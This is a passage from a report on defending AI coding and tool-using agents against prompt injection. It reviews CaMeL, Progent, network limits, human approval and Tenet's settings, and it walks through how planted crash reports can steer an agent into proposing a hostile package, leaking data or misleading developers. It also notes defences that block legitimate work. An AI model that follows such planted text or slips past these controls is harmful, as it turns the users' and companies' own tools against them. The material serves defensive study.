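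The published results come from AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 tasks in areas such as banking, messaging and travel, and 629 test cases with planted text. Narisetty and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and blocked every attack of the kind it was designed to stop. It used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

These figures come from 2025 tests with OpenAI's o3 model, so a current model might well complete more tasks. The security result should stay valid for longer because it depends on the interpreter and its policies. But for the agents in this report, the drop in task completion could be much larger than seven percentage points. Someone who asks for a payment or a calendar entry usually knows the steps in advance, whereas someone debugging a crash has to read the error before deciding what to look at next.

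Narisetty and colleagues call tasks in which untrusted text must influence the next action the deepest open problem in this area. CaMeL asks the user to approve such actions, which brings back the weaknesses of human approval. Narisetty and colleagues also cite AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks, which found that CaMeL and similar defences had trouble setting suitable policies and sometimes blocked legitimate work.

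CaMeL's labels can also miss information that leaks through a choice. For example, a program might send one of two harmless replies depending on whether a customer's private record shows a debt. Neither reply contains the record, but anyone who knows the rule can tell from the reply whether the customer is in debt. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* shows that labels which follow only the data don't stop such a leak. CaMeL has a strict mode intended to stop it, but the paper didn't analyse that mode.

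The first label also has to be right, because every later check relies on it. FIDES, a related system, treats a value as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. A company could easily make that mistake when copying customers' complaints into an internal ticketing system.

Researchers were still developing these ideas in autumn 2026. *LLM Agent Capabilities Should Follow Task Intent and Context Source* (2026) and *PACE* (2026) are both about tying an agent's permissions to the source of its information.

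### Limits on what the agent does next

Companies can use simpler controls without rebuilding an agent around two models. The most reliable is to remove tools the agent doesn't need. When it does need a dangerous tool, a separate program can check each request.

Progent, one such program, compares the name and details of every tool call with a set of rules. Its developers report that it cut the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. When Narisetty and colleagues repeated part of the test with a small open model, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. Text written specifically to get past Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time, though the researchers acknowledge that the rate may be low just because their attack was weak.

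In their test, Progent cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls. The small model also wrote some of Progent's rules, so the drop in completed tasks might be smaller with a better model. Narisetty and colleagues work for LaunchSafe, which is building security products on this kind of check, but they report its drawbacks plainly.

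Limits on outgoing connections take relatively little work and can stop an agent from either downloading a hostile package or leaking a key. OpenAI turns network access off by default for commands in Codex's local sandbox. Codex also searches a stored index of the web by default instead of fetching live pages, although OpenAI still advises treating the results as untrusted.

Human approval works best when it is rare. MCP's specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions. Churchill suggests letting an agent read logs, compare alerts and restart a named service under fixed conditions on its own, and asking a person only about actions that are hard to reverse, such as changing permissions or releasing code.

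OpenAI also offers "automatic approval review", in which a model examines some of Codex's requests. This could spare people many routine prompts. But planted text might fool the reviewing model too, particularly if it reads the same error report, so the review is a weaker safeguard than a fixed rule.

Tenet's agent-jackstop combines several of these measures. *Agentjacking at DEF CON 34* (Callahan, 2026) describes it as ready-made settings for Cursor and Claude Code that a company can install centrally on its employees' computers. Besides its network block and command approval, it prevents programs launched by the agent from reading stored credentials, and it tells the agent to treat tool output as untrusted. That kind of warning failed in Tenet's own tests, but the other three measures don't depend on the model obeying a warning.

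The tool supports only two products, and none of the coverage gives an attack success rate with the tool switched on. Tenet also has a commercial reason to present it as incomplete. SecurityWeek reports that the company came out of stealth in June 2026 to sell protection from rogue agents, and Tenet told SC Media that "sandboxes and prompt hardening are not enough". Tenet says the "real fix" is software that watches what an agent is about to do and can stop it.

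Tenet is right that a sandbox wouldn't stop a harmful change made through an approved connection, as in the Cloudflare attack. But a short list of permitted actions would stop many such changes without the need to judge the agent's behaviour. The published coverage doesn't show that Tenet's monitoring would do better. A company can adopt the free settings now and ask for trial results before buying anything.

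### An agent that can only propose a fix

Suppose a coding agent reads Sentry reports and the project's source code. It can propose a change for a developer to review, but it can't run commands, reach the internet or accept its own proposal. This set-up is sensible and would have stopped Tenet's June attack at the point where the agent ran the package. The table shows what an outsider could still try.

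| Aim of the planted text | Can the agent do it itself? | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Run a hostile package | No | The agent adds the package to the project, and another system or person installs it |
| Send out private data | No | The agent proposes code that sends the data when the app runs |
| Weaken a security setting | No | A reviewer accepts the change as a bug fix |
| Distract from a real fault | Yes, in its report | Developers look in the wrong place |

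The first row needs particular care because many projects automatically build and test a proposal before anyone has read it, which may install any new packages. Denying the agent internet access doesn't help if the build machine has a connection. The proposal also comes from the company's own agent, so GitHub's usual limits on outsiders' changes may not apply. The company should test the agent's proposals on a machine with no secrets and no access to anything valuable.

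The proposal then goes to a developer for review. Suppose the false report describes a crash on the payment page and attributes it to an old library. The agent finds that the page does use the library, replaces it with the one the report recommends, and writes a clear explanation with correct line numbers. The tests pass. The developer, tired after a long day, sees a small, tidy change linked to an entry in the company's own error tracker. If the previous 200 proposals were fine, the developer might reasonably accept this one after a minute.

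A reviewer can miss a harmful change without being especially careless. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that an agent can introduce harmful behaviour in many ways that a user would struggle to spot, and Pasquini's team saw an agent add accurate details to a false diagnosis. The agent's explanation is therefore poor evidence that the change is safe.

Software can find some warning signs more easily than a tired person can. Hyrax (2026), a company that sells automated code review, lists new code that reads environment variables, contacts domains the project hasn't used before, or changes files near credentials. Any new package belongs on that list too. A project could require a second reviewer whenever one of these appears. Hyrax argues that reviewing code changes is the check that will last. But Hyrax sells that kind of review, and Tenet sells a product that works while the agent is running,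 so neither is neutral about where companies should spend their money.

The company could also restrict what the agent learns from the report. A quarantined model or an ordinary program might pass on only the type of error, a file and line number that exist in the project, and how often the error occurred. An outsider could still send the agent to the wrong line but couldn't recommend a package to it. The agent would do worse on errors whose explanation is in the message, and a developer would have to handle those.

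None of this protects a developer who reads the agent's summary and believes it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that controls on actions don't stop misleading text, and the CaMeL paper explicitly excludes that problem. In this example, the planted report could waste the developer's afternoon even if the agent proposed no change.

### Who should make these changes

The data platforms, the companies that make agents and the organisations that use them can each say the problem is someone else's to solve. Sentry reportedly left it to model makers, who don't promise to solve it. The MCP project tells developers to use fixed controls, rather than its hints, for anything that must be guaranteed, and lets each client decide how far to trust a server. Tenet favours controls that run alongside the agent.

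Much of the advice is therefore for the organisation that connects the agent. Brown, the adviser IANS quotes, recommends that companies treat these data stores "as open to anyone" and limit what an agent may do with their contents. NHIMG, an industry group that sells security courses, argues that whoever runs the boundary between trusted and untrusted systems is accountable for checking the labels that cross it. Only the organisation knows which tools it has combined, so it can't leave this job entirely to others.

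A company that runs an agent can't protect it well without help from the companies that make its tools. Sentry knows which events arrived with a public key, and an outside company can't reliably work that out from the text its agent receives. Cursor and Anthropic decide whether their coding agents, when newly installed, ask before running a command. Those defaults probably matter more than any written guidance, as they did for agents on GitHub.

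Sentry could mark which parts of a crash report a stranger could have written, even if it can't tell true reports from false ones. It could add this marking to its own tool output without waiting for MCP, but clients would need to recognise the marking before they could enforce any rules based on it.
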